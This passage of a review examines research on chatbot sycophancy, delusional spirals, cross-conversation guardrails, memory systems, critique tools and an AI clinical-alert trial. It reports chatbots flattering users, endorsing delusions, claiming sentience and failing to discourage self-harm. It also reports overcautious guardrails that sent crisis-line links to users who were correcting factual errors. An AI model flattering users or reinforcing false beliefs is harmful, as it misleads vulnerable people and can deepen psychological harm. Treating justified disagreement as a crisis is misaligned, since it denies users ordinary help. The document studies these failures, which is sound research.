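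The link is plausible, but a comparison of two models can't establish it, because they differ in many other ways. Pulipaka and colleagues provide stronger evidence by changing only the instructions given to a model. In September 2026, they tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations with a simulated user who sent five messages. In 390 scenarios, the user pushed for undeserved agreement, praise or blame. Another 110 tested whether the model acknowledged the user's feelings accurately and respected their choices. The researchers use the term "paternalism trap" for cases where a model fails this second test because it keeps to the facts but becomes cold or dismissive.

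An instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight models but made each of them worse at acknowledging the user. The researchers then tested four of the models with a prompt that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. The table shows failure rates for two of those four.

| Instructions | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophancy | Gemini 3.8 Flash: poor acknowledgement | GPT-6 Astra: sycophancy | GPT-6 Astra: poor acknowledgement |
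|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

The combined prompt removed more than half of the sycophancy in both models without making them colder. It reduced sycophancy less than the accuracy prompt did, so some of the trade-off remained. The researchers had also adjusted it by hand to do well on their own scoring rules, and they present it as an example of what a prompt can achieve, not as a recommended fix.

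Developers should measure both sycophancy and failure to acknowledge the user properly, because a model can rank best on one and worst on the other. Under ordinary instructions, Grok 4.6 had the lowest sycophancy rate of the eight models, at 26.2 percent. But it failed to acknowledge the user properly in 26.4 percent of cases, while no other model did so in more than 5.5 percent.

None of the models failed the rule on changing position in response to good evidence, with or without the accuracy prompt. In contrast, the small models trained to resist pressure lost much of their ability to update, although a prompt is a much milder intervention than training.

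The rates in the table are too high to describe everyday conversations because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, where possible, kept one that another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had failed. A language model, GLM-5.3-Flash, did the grading. On a separate set of conversations, it agreed with human graders about as well as they agreed with each other.

### What users can ask for

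Many chatbots let users save instructions that apply to every conversation. The results above suggest asking for both accuracy and consideration, for example: "Tell me the most serious problem first, and say plainly if you would advise against the idea. Be considerate about it." An instruction such as "be brutally honest" signals that the user wants criticism, and a sycophantic model may then supply criticism that the work doesn't deserve.

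A user can also leave out information that encourages flattery, such as whose plan it is, or describe a dispute from the other person's side. This takes effort, and few people will do it when they are upset, so it can't replace better training.

### Encouragement and flattery

A rule against praise would be simple to enforce, but it would remove useful information. People learning a skill need to know what they are doing well, and someone who has had a bad week may need kindness more than analysis.

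*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a reply is sycophantic only if it meets three conditions. The user must give a cue, such as a belief or a hope, the reply must shift towards that cue, and the shift must make the reply less sound, for instance by leaving out a necessary correction or overstating the evidence. Warmth and agreement are not enough by themselves. The researchers tried these conditions on only 48 examples, so it is unclear how consistently people would apply them to real conversations.

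The rule gives sensible results for the café. The owner clearly hopes to hear that the plan is good. Mentioning ten years of kitchen experience is fair, because it is true, relevant, and doesn't hide the problem with the rent. "You have a real edge" is a stronger claim than the plan supports. Listing only the strengths meets all three conditions, because it leaves out the rent.

Encouragement can also be justified when success is unlikely. Suppose someone wants to send their first short story to a magazine that accepts one in a hundred. Encouraging them to submit it may be good advice, because a rejection would do little harm and they might learn something, but telling them the editors will love it is flattery, because the chatbot has no grounds for that prediction. If the magazine charged a £200 reading fee, the chatbot would need a better reason than the writer's hopes to recommend submitting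 at all.

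## Guardrails for long conversations and growing delusions

One flattering reply about a short story does little harm, but the danger grows when a chatbot approves of the same doubtful idea for weeks and the user takes each approval as a reason to go further. A *delusional spiral* is a long exchange in which user and chatbot strengthen a false belief turn by turn.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The Human Line Project, a support organisation, has documented almost 300 such cases. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) notes that a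 causal link is still unproven.

### Why checks on single messages miss a spiral

*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) describes a gradual course from ordinary use to more personal topics, then to unusual ideas the user wants the chatbot to confirm, and then to fixed beliefs and withdrawal from other people. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) points out that each reply may look harmless while the conversation as a whole indicates that the user is becoming psychotic.

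Suppose a man asks about patterns in prime numbers, then whether his own pattern is new, then whether it could break encryption. Three weeks later he asks how to contact a security agency. The chatbot can answer this correctly with a public phone number, and a checker that sees only this exchange would have no reason to block the answer. Only the earlier messages show that he wrongly believes he has made a discovery and is about to report it.

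*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. The chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5 percent of its messages and presented itself as sentient in 21.2 percent. On average, conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages at a similar point. The romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to express it. The median conversation had only 14 messages, so a check that starts afresh with each new chat could miss a spiral that develops across several chats.

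A longer conversation can also make the model less safe. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 excerpts from 18 such users' conversations, had newer models write the next replies, and used another model to grade them. When the user had expressed suicidal thoughts, 30.0 percent of replies failed to discourage self-harm. That share rose to 41.1 percent when the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the input. Safety tests that use short conversations will therefore tend to underestimate the problem.

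### How belief shifts in the Bayesian model

Chandra and colleagues used a mathematical model to ask whether sycophancy could mislead even a user who reasons perfectly from what she is told. The user is unsure about a fact $H$, which is either 0 or 1. In their example, $H = 1$ means that vaccines are safe and $H = 0$ means that they are dangerous. The true value is 1, and she starts with 50 percent confidence in each. Every round has four steps:

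1. The user states an opinion, which the model picks at random according to her current belief. If she is 70 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70 percent of the time.
2. The bot privately receives two pieces of evidence, such as the day's headlines. Each one has a 60 percent chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40 percent chance of pointing away from it.
3. The bot mentions one of them. With probability $\pi$ it is sycophantic and makes whichever claim most strengthens the opinion she has just stated, true or not. Otherwise, it picks a headline at random and reports it accurately.
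4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

A "naive" user assumes that the bot always picks at random. When it reports an alarming headline, she revises her odds like this:

$$\frac{P(H=0)}{P(H=1)} \;\rightarrow\; \frac{P(H=0)}{P(H=1)} \times \frac{0.6}{0.4}$$

The first alarming headline raises her confidence that vaccines are dangerous from 50 to 60 percent, and a second raises it to 69 percent. After hearing twelve more alarming headlines than reassuring ones, she is over 99 percent sure. The researchers call this a catastrophic spiral because she might then act on the belief, for example by cancelling a vaccination.

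A user who leans towards the false belief is more likely to state it. A sycophantic bot then supports it, which makes her more likely to state it again. This happens even though the bot has no aim of persuading her of anything.

The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. With an impartial bot, catastrophic spirals were very rare (fewer than 1 in 100, judging by the model's numbers). With a bot that was sycophantic in every round, half of the users spiraled this way. Even at $\pi = 0.1$, the rate was significantly higher than with the impartial bot. A bot that made up claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also misled people, but always less often than the sycophantic one, so sycophancy adds a danger beyond that of hallucination.

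### When the bot tells only the truth

Chandra and colleagues next allowed the bot to report only true headlines, as a system with perfect retrieval and fact-checking might. Spirals became less common, but their rate still rose with $\pi$, and the increase was again significant even at $\pi = 0.1$.

The numbers in the model show why. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, a sycophantic bot can support her whenever at least one of the two true headlines is alarming, which has a probability of $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$. If she says they are safe, it reports an alarming headline only when both are, with a probability of $0.4^2 = 0.16$. Let $b$ be her confidence in the false belief. If the bot is sycophantic in every round, she hears an alarming headline with probability

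$$0.64b + 0.16(1-b)$$

This exceeds one half when $b$ is above about 0.71. If the first three headlines are alarming, she reaches 77 percent, and after that, true statements are more likely to move her away from the truth than towards it.

Such a conversation would pass a fact-check, as would the café reply that listed only the plan's strengths. To prevent the spiral, the system would have to choose evidence without regard to the user's opinion, or report both headlines.

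### When the user knows about sycophancy

An "informed" user knows how the bot works but not how sycophantic it is, so she estimates its sycophancy, $\pi$, along with $H$. Informed users spiraled much less often. With the bot that could invent claims, they still spiraled significantly more often than with an impartial bot when $\pi$ was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above 0.5 the rate fell, because a bot that nearly always agrees is easy to spot. The truthful bot misled informed users more often than the bot that could invent claims, probably because selective truths make sycophancy harder to detect.

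The remaining risk in the model is small. When a user who understands her source correctly is 99 percent sure, she is right at least 99 percent of the time. If she starts from even odds, she will therefore become that sure of the false belief in at most about 1 percent of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considered possible. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the two remedies can make the extra risk small, but point out that 0.1 percent of a billion users is still a million people.

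Real users will probably do worse than the informed user in the model. Torres and another man, Allan Brooks, came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but continued to spiral. Unlike the simulated user, most people also hear from friends, newspapers and doctors, which should slow a spiral. Someone who has cut ties with his family, as Torres did, has lost some of that protection. Warning users about sycophancy is worthwhile, but it can't replace making the chatbot less sycophantic.

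### How memory carries a mistake into later conversations

Starting a new chat can help a user who has argued with a chatbot for too long, but a memory feature may carry the old mistake into it. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep, which extract short notes from a conversation and later add them to the model's input.

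The researchers generated conversations in which a user expressed a plausible misconception about science, medicine or morality. They gave the model a related multiple-choice question, along with either the full conversation or notes from it. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched from the right answer to the wrong one suggested by the misconception.

| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
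|---|---|---|
| Full earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

The notes did more damage than the conversation they came from. Memory systems tend to record what the user said and drop the assistant's reply, so a note can preserve the misconception without the correction. With Mem0, the rate on the moral questions was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's view (43.7 percent) or criticised it (42.1 percent). It fell to 6.9 percent only when the user accepted the criticism, which someone with a firm delusion is unlikely to do.

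The effect on factual questions was small in absolute terms. On moral questions, a model may treat the stored view as a preference it should respect, which is a different failure from accepting a false claim. The conversations were also synthetic and short, and none involved a delusion. But the study shows that a memory system can undo a correction the chatbot has already made.

Bensal and colleagues tried three remedies on Mem0. Adding a warning to the prompt that memories may contain misconceptions cut the rate on moral questions from 41.0 to 26.5 percent, but slightly reduced accuracy on a separate test of recall. Including the assistant's messages in the extraction cut the rate to 20.3 percent, and replacing the notes with a summary of both sides cut it to 12.8 percent. Neither harmed recall.

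The researchers consider neither of the last two ready for use. The second often recorded the assistant's correction as one of the user's own beliefs, and the summaries had no way to reconcile new information with old. The researchers recommend keeping both positions and labelling who holds each one. For the man with the prime numbers, a good note would be "User thinks his pattern breaks encryption; the assistant found an error in step 3."

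### From warning signs to a safer reply

A guardrail against growing delusions first has to detect signs that build up over many turns. In *AI Psychosis* (2026), Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues scored every turn of simulated conversations for language typical of delusions. Some simulated users imitated people who had posted often in Reddit forums about experiences such as paranoia and hearing voices. Their scores rose over 34 turns, while those of users modelled on other Reddit posters stayed level or fell. The rise was much smaller when the chatbot was given the current score and adjusted its replies. But the simulated users were language models and the score measures wording, so it is unclear how much this would change a real person's beliefs.

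Guardrails need to do more than detect distress. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) simulated matched conversations in which the user was equally distressed but only one version included a delusion. Six models detected the distress about equally often in both versions, but directed the user towards help up to 4.5 times less often when the delusion was present. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5 percent of turns, compared with 53 to 61 percent for the three smallest open models.

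Instructing the models to assess the user's distress before replying did not close this gap. They did better when they first assessed whether the user was delusional and then wrote themselves guidance on how to respond. But this approach depended on the model detecting the delusion, and the most vulnerable models did not do so reliably.

Once the system detects a risk, it can add a warning to the model's input or send the conversation to a different model. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would route sensitive conversations to its reasoning models. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system decides message by message and that the switch is temporary.

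A model that takes over in the middle of a delusional spiral still has to continue from the earlier messages. *DelusionEval* comes close to testing this, because it gave newer models excerpts from conversations that users had mostly held with GPT-4o. On these excerpts, gpt-5.4 produced delusional content, such as endorsing the user's false belief or claiming to be sentient, 15.6 percent of the time, compared with 50.3 percent for GPT-4o when it answered them again. Switching models can therefore help a great deal, but a newer model is not always better. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also newer than GPT-4o, had a rate of 64.1 percent.

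### Responding without endorsing the belief

Clinicians try to acknowledge a patient's fear without agreeing with the delusion behind it, an approach that Aquilina and colleagues call "non-collusive empathy". OpenAI gives an example in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). A user writes that aircraft are targeting him and stealing his thoughts. The reply acknowledges that he is frightened, says that no aircraft can steal or insert thoughts, suggests slow breathing and other calming exercises, and recommends contacting a doctor, a friend or a crisis line.

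The reply is far better than agreeing with him, but two parts are debatable. According to research that Aquilina and colleagues cite, psychiatrists question a delusion only cautiously, because a patient who feels contradicted may become defensive and stop cooperating. The reply also ends with "Let's keep talking" and a question about what frightens him most. That may keep him calm until he finds help, or it may prolong a conversation he would be better off leaving.

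Refusing to continue the conversation can also be dangerous. A frightened person may have nobody else to talk to at that moment, and a sudden refusal could seem to confirm that others are working against him. It is usually better to refuse only the dangerous part of a request, such as instructions for self-harm, and keep talking about safety and who could help.

A milder step is to remind the user to take a break, as OpenAI has done in long ChatGPT sessions. The reminder gives the user a chance to sleep or speak to someone else, but it doesn't correct the belief, and the next session may resume where the last one stopped.

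The last step is to involve people at the company. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a small team that reviews conversations in which a user appears to be planning to harm others. The team can ban the account, and if the threat is serious and imminent, OpenAI may inform the police. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police under this policy, to protect users' privacy.

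### OpenAI's changes of October 2025

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025 after working with more than 170 mental health experts. It also expanded access to crisis lines and rerouted sensitive conversations that had started with other models. Its main claim was that replies falling short of its own standards had become 65 to 80 percent less common. The table compares this with two other measures from the same announcement. The percentages show the reduction in unsatisfactory replies, and those for the automated tests are calculated from the published compliance rates.

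| Type of conversation | Real traffic, compared with August's GPT-5 | Automated test, compared with the previous GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | about 80% | 94% | 42% |

The clinicians saw the smallest improvement in every row. The measures use different conversations and different earlier models, so their results needn't match. The clinicians' ratings are the best guide to quality because they don't depend on an automated grader, though the clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

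All the figures are relative, so a 65 percent reduction could mean a fall from 20 to 7 percent of replies or from 2 to 0.7 percent, which would leave very different numbers of people at risk. OpenAI also reported that its latest models stayed over 95 percent reliable in difficult long conversations about self-harm and suicide. It chose the test cases because models were likely to fail on them, so those results do not describe typical use.

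### Connecting signs across conversations

In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", which are short notes that a separate model writes about signs of danger in earlier conversations. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI says it keeps the notes for a limited time and does not use them for personalisation.

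OpenAI ran its own tests of GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, on difficult cases. Safe responses across several conversations improved by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent for harm to others. The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, but an average accuracy score can hide a few serious errors. If a note recorded a novelist's murder plot as a real plan, the system might wrongly treat her later questions as suspicious.

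OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar safeguard called "safety context", which combines signals from several conversations. OpenAI tested Astra with and without it on conversations about self-harm and violence where usually no single message reveals the user's intention. It reports that Astra did significantly better with the safeguard on every set of tests. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, so the results do not estimate how often Astra fails in ordinary conversations.

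Both safeguards target self-harm and violence. They might not help the man with the prime numbers, who threatens nobody, even though his messages over three weeks follow the pattern of a spiral. A system could use the same method to detect growing delusions, but it would have to judge which unusual beliefs are delusions, and chatbots mostly can't verify what people tell them about their lives.

### Missed cases, false alarms and privacy

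OpenAI estimates that about 0.01 percent of messages, or 100 in a million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

| Per million messages | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases caught | 90 | 50 |
| Real cases missed | 10 | 50 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 100 |

With the sensitive setting, about 8 percent of the alarms are real, even though the detector wrongly flags one in a thousand ordinary messages. The strict setting raises the share of real alarms to a third but misses half of the people who need help. OpenAI accepts the same trade-off and says that a detector that finds enough of the real cases must also produce some false alarms.

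How sensitive an alarm should be depends on what it triggers. A thousand false alarms do little harm if they only make the next reply more careful, but they are a serious intrusion if each one sends a private conversation to a human reviewer. A mistaken report to the police would be worse still. A company can therefore use a sensitive setting for careful replies and require much stronger evidence before it involves people.

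Even a mild response, such as a link to a crisis line, can be a mistake. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) quotes a Reddit user who says ChatGPT repeatedly sent them links to a mental health crisis line when they tried to correct its factual errors. Nobody can verify the story, but it shows how a guardrail can treat justified disagreement as a sign of a mental health crisis. Someone who has had this experience may ignore the same link when they need it.

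Detecting problems across conversations also requires the company to keep a record of people's worst moments. Users who know this may hide suicidal thoughts or move to a service with fewer safeguards. Keeping notes short and accurate and having them expire reduces the intrusion. Letting users see and correct the notes would reduce it further, although a user in crisis might delete a note that could help.

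### What independent tests and user outcomes show

*DelusionEval* and *Lost in Delusion* come from outside the companies, although an OpenAI grant helped pay for *DelusionEval*. Both test models through developer interfaces, without the routing, memory or break reminders of the finished products. The products could be safer than these results suggest because of their guardrails, or less safe because of their memory. *DelusionEval* also relies on a grading method that matched human judgements only 78 percent of the time in earlier checks.

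These studies and company reports counted safer replies. None measured whether guardrails improved users' lives, such as by helping them sleep, contact a doctor or give up a false belief. It is reasonable to expect that fewer replies endorsing delusions will mean less harm, but it is unknown how much less, or how many people are driven away by a false alarm or an abrupt change of tone.

OpenAI and other developers could learn more about a guardrail's effects by introducing it for some users before others. Some weeks later, they could ask consenting users in both groups about their sleep, relationships and beliefs. In their study of chat logs, Moore and colleagues recommend that companies share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers and public health authorities.

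## Tools that question and check the user's own work

Guardrails act when a conversation looks dangerous, but designers have also proposed tools that challenge people during ordinary work. Such a tool might criticise a draft, ask a question before answering, make users commit to a judgement before they see its advice, or warn them about a likely mistake.

### Tools that criticise instead of writing

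*AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (Sarkar, 2024) describes a user asking Microsoft's Bing chatbot how to evaluate the legacy of Thomas Jefferson. The chatbot replied that, by general consensus, Jefferson was a contradictory figure who championed democracy but owned hundreds of slaves. This answer would pass a fact-check, but a historian would ask who had reached this consensus, from which sources, and how other accounts differ.

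Sarkar, who works at Microsoft Research, wants AI systems to raise such questions themselves, and calls a system that does this a *provocateur*. It points out weak arguments and assumptions in the user's work and questions whether the task is worth doing at all, but leaves the writing to the user. Given the café plan, a provocateur would put a note beside the sales forecast: "Where does the figure of 40 customers a day come from?"

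Sarkar acknowledges that constant criticism would frustrate users, so he looks for ways to build the challenge into the document instead of a chat. A word processor could map the claims in an argument and link them to evidence, and a spreadsheet could prompt users for the assumptions behind a projection. He is encouraged by education research in which software that periodically asked readers questions about a text improved their comprehension lastingly. But he warns that results from students may not apply to professionals, and that designers still don't know how many challenges to show, or when.

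Sarkar and four co-authors have since built a prototype, described in *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot* (2024), that adds critiques to work done with generative AI. A later study, *It makes you think* (2025), reports that provocations help restore critical thinking to such work. That is encouraging, but people can think hard about a decision and still get it wrong, so tests should also measure whether the decisions are right.

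Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024), in *Antagonistic AI*, consider systems that are rude, dismissive or confrontational. They distinguish three kinds of antagonism: adversarial, in which the system tries to beat the user; argumentative, in which it opposes the user's ideas; and personal, in which it attacks the user's behaviour, appearance or character. They suggest such systems might help people question their assumptions or build resilience.

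The researchers' evidence comes from prompts they tried themselves and from a two-hour workshop in which 17 people invented antagonistic products. One imagined product would step in when its user was about to overspend on takeaway food. One researcher kept using a prompt called "Debbie Downer", which harshly criticises every idea, because they found it so useful for brainstorming. Another received a reply from the model Llama 2 that called quitting smoking a stupid idea. Neither the prompts nor the workshop tested whether antagonism improves anyone's work or life.

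Cai and colleagues would require users to opt in, and would have the system consider the user's state of mind and explain the purpose of the hostility. These are sensible conditions, but most work needs only the argumentative kind of challenge, which doesn't have to be rude. A critic that attacks every idea also has the same weakness as a flatterer: its overall verdict doesn't depend on whether the idea is good, so only its particular objections can be useful.

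### Making users decide first

People who see an AI's suggestion before thinking about a problem may simply accept it. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three *cognitive forcing functions*, designs that make people think before taking advice. Participants saw a picture of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested a replacement, but on a quarter of the questions it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates.

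In one forcing design, participants decided before they saw the suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button, and in the third, they waited 30 seconds for it. The simpler designs showed the suggestion and an explanation straight away, in one case with a note when the AI was unsure. The analysis covered 199 people, and the table shows how often they chose the right ingredient to remove.

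| | All questions | Questions the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown straight away | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people using the forcing designs did more than three times as well as those who saw the suggestion straight away, but still much worse than people with no AI. Across all the questions, the forcing designs did not significantly improve performance.

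This may be because the forcing designs gained 19 percentage points on the quarter of questions that the AI got wrong but, judging by the averages, lost about 5 points on the rest. With these figures, forcing people to think first raises the overall score only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. The 5-point loss may partly be due to chance, but the trade-off is plausible, because people who are readier to reject bad advice will sometimes reject good advice too. With a more accurate AI, a forcing design would make most sense where following a wrong suggestion does much more harm than ignoring a right one.

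The data support a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that people did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. On a five-point scale, participants' wish to use the system frequently averaged 3.62 for the forcing designs and 3.78 for the simpler ones, which was not a significant difference. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from each other either, so the study can't show that the most effective one was the least popular.

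The researchers found that participants who liked and trusted the system less did better on the questions it got wrong. This is a correlation, and the cause could run the other way, since someone who distrusts an AI is less likely to copy its mistakes.

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of fully correct answers from 2 to 11 percent among people who enjoy demanding mental work, as measured by a short questionnaire. Yet these people liked the forcing designs less than the simpler ones. The other participants liked both kinds about equally, but their improvement, from 3 to 6 percent, was not statistically significant. A forcing design may therefore be least helpful to the people most inclined to accept a suggestion without thinking.

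### When the challenge itself is wrong

A mistaken challenge can leave people worse informed than no challenge. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 people in the United States. One group saw a fact-check by ChatGPT 3.5 under every headline, and a second could click to see it. A third group saw fact-checks written by people, and a fourth saw only the headlines. Within each group, some participants said whether they believed each headline and others said whether they would share it.

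ChatGPT labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It did much worse on the 20 true headlines, labelling three true and four false, and was unsure about the other 13.

The researchers measured *discernment*, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 points. ChatGPT's fact-checks did not improve it, whether people had to see them or could choose to. When ChatGPT called a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by 13 points. When its answer about a false headline was uncertain, belief rose by 9 points, perhaps because readers took the uncertainty as a sign that the story might be true.

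The human fact-checks helped mostly by leading people to believe more of the true headlines, while belief in the false ones hardly changed. ChatGPT could confirm only three of the true headlines, which probably explains much of its failure. In a news feed where nine in ten headlines were true, about two thirds of its "false" verdicts would be wrong.

A current model with web search would probably recognise far more of the true headlines, so the study is a poor guide to how accurate AI fact-checks are now. It is still useful evidence that wrong and uncertain verdicts can both mislead readers.

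### Arguing with a firm belief

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested a longer, more personal challenge. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that persuaded them. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation. A control group talked to the AI about an unrelated topic.

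The dialogues reduced belief in the chosen theory by about 20 percent on average, and the effect was still there two months later. People also became less convinced of other conspiracy theories the dialogue hadn't covered. Costello and colleagues published corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now include 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, but the estimated reduction is still about 20 percent.

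Most participants still believed the conspiracy theory after the conversation. With a reduction of this size, someone who had rated a theory 80 out of 100 would still rate it 64. Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories* quotes the psychologist Robbie Sutton, who called the study an important step forward but argued that the psychological needs behind such beliefs remain.

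The chatbot's arguments were also unusually accurate. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of its claims true, 0.8 percent misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. This may help explain why the dialogues worked and ChatGPT's verdicts on headlines didn't, but the studies differ in other ways. A dialogue can address the evidence that a particular person finds convincing, while a label gives every reader the same verdict. The headlines were recent news, whereas people have written about many conspiracy theories for years, so a model is more likely to have learned the facts about them.

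*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, reports a similar effect for a type of belief with a long history. Costello, Pennycook and Rand are among the six researchers, so the study extends the original finding but is not an independent replication.

The chatbot's task in these dialogues was to refute the belief. The results therefore show that a model can challenge a false belief effectively, but they give little evidence about whether an ordinary chatbot would do so unprompted. They are also weak evidence about delusions, because a person in a delusional spiral may have formed the belief with the help of the same chatbot that now disputes it.

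### Alerts during a medical consultation

A tool that checks a professional's work has to be right, and it has to alert the person while they can still change course. Michigan Public (July 2026) described Njeri, a clinician in Nairobi who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest, a possible sign of a heart defect. She said she would have missed it on any other day and credited an AI tool that double-checks her work. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

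The tool, AI Consult, belongs to Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how Penda developed the tool and what happened when officers used it.

In the first version, officers had to press a button to get feedback, and they did so in only about 60 percent of visits. In the second, GPT-4o checks the record automatically whenever an officer finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, but the officer makes every decision. A green tick means it found no problem. A yellow bell offers advice that the officer can open or ignore, and a red alert covers the screen until the officer acknowledges it.

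Penda had considered running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy. By then, the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. The check also had to be fast for this reason, so Penda preferred GPT-4o to slower reasoning models, and its engineers got the average response time below three seconds.

Penda set the threshold for a red alert through repeated testing. An early version raised a red alert whenever the notes left out parts of the patient's history. These alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed the officers' routine too much, so Penda relaxed the rule. It kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature or pulse, because a sound diagnosis depends on them. Penda made these changes by rewriting the model's instructions and adding examples of red, yellow and green cases.

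Even after this tuning, the colours were only a rough guide. Independent physicians judged the records of a sample of visits. The table shows how often they found an error in each part of a visit, grouped by the last colour AI Consult gave that part.

| Last colour | Tests ordered | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 29% | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 33% | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 31% | 21% | 34% |

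Errors in diagnosis and treatment were about twice as likely with a red alert as with a green tick, but the colour made no difference for the choice of tests. A green tick was weak reassurance, because the physicians judged that about a third of the treatments that received one contained an error. Some of the mismatch between the tool's ratings and the physicians' judgments may come from the physicians, who agreed with each other only moderately better than chance would predict.

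### Fewer errors on paper

Penda randomly gave half of the officers in each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult between January and April 2025. The study covers 39,579 visits (the abstract gives 39,849, but the two groups add up to the lower figure). The physicians rated 5,666 of these visits without knowing which officers had used the tool. The table shows results for the main period, which began in March, with error rates calculated from the published reductions.

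| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests ordered | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

These are useful improvements for a tool that only comments on the officer's own work. But the physicians saw only the written record, and officers with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may reflect better notes more than better care. When two OpenAI models graded the same kind of records, the reductions in treatment errors were 19 and 22 percent, larger than in the physicians' ratings. The researchers suggest this could be because a language model was also checking the notes as officers wrote them. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

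The alerts had little effect at first. In the opening weeks, 35 to 40 percent of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as in the other group, where the tool ran without showing its output. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the officers, and told each officer how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The rate fell to 20 percent. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4 percent in the first month to 13 percent in the main period. Penda had also made the tool faster and more reliable, so coaching may not explain all of the improvement.

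Officers seem to have learned from the alerts as well. The share of visits in which the first check of some part of the record came back red fell from 45 to 35 percent among those who could see the alerts, and stayed level among those who couldn't. Visits took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

Patients' reports showed no clear benefit from AI Consult. About a week after the visit, 3.8 percent of patients whose officer had used it said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and Penda had answers from fewer than 40 percent of patients.

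### The later trial of patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether the tool helped patients. Between April and July 2025, the trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. Its main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

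Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose officers had AI Consult and 2.0 percent of patients whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the tool's estimated effect was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The tool may therefore have a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely.

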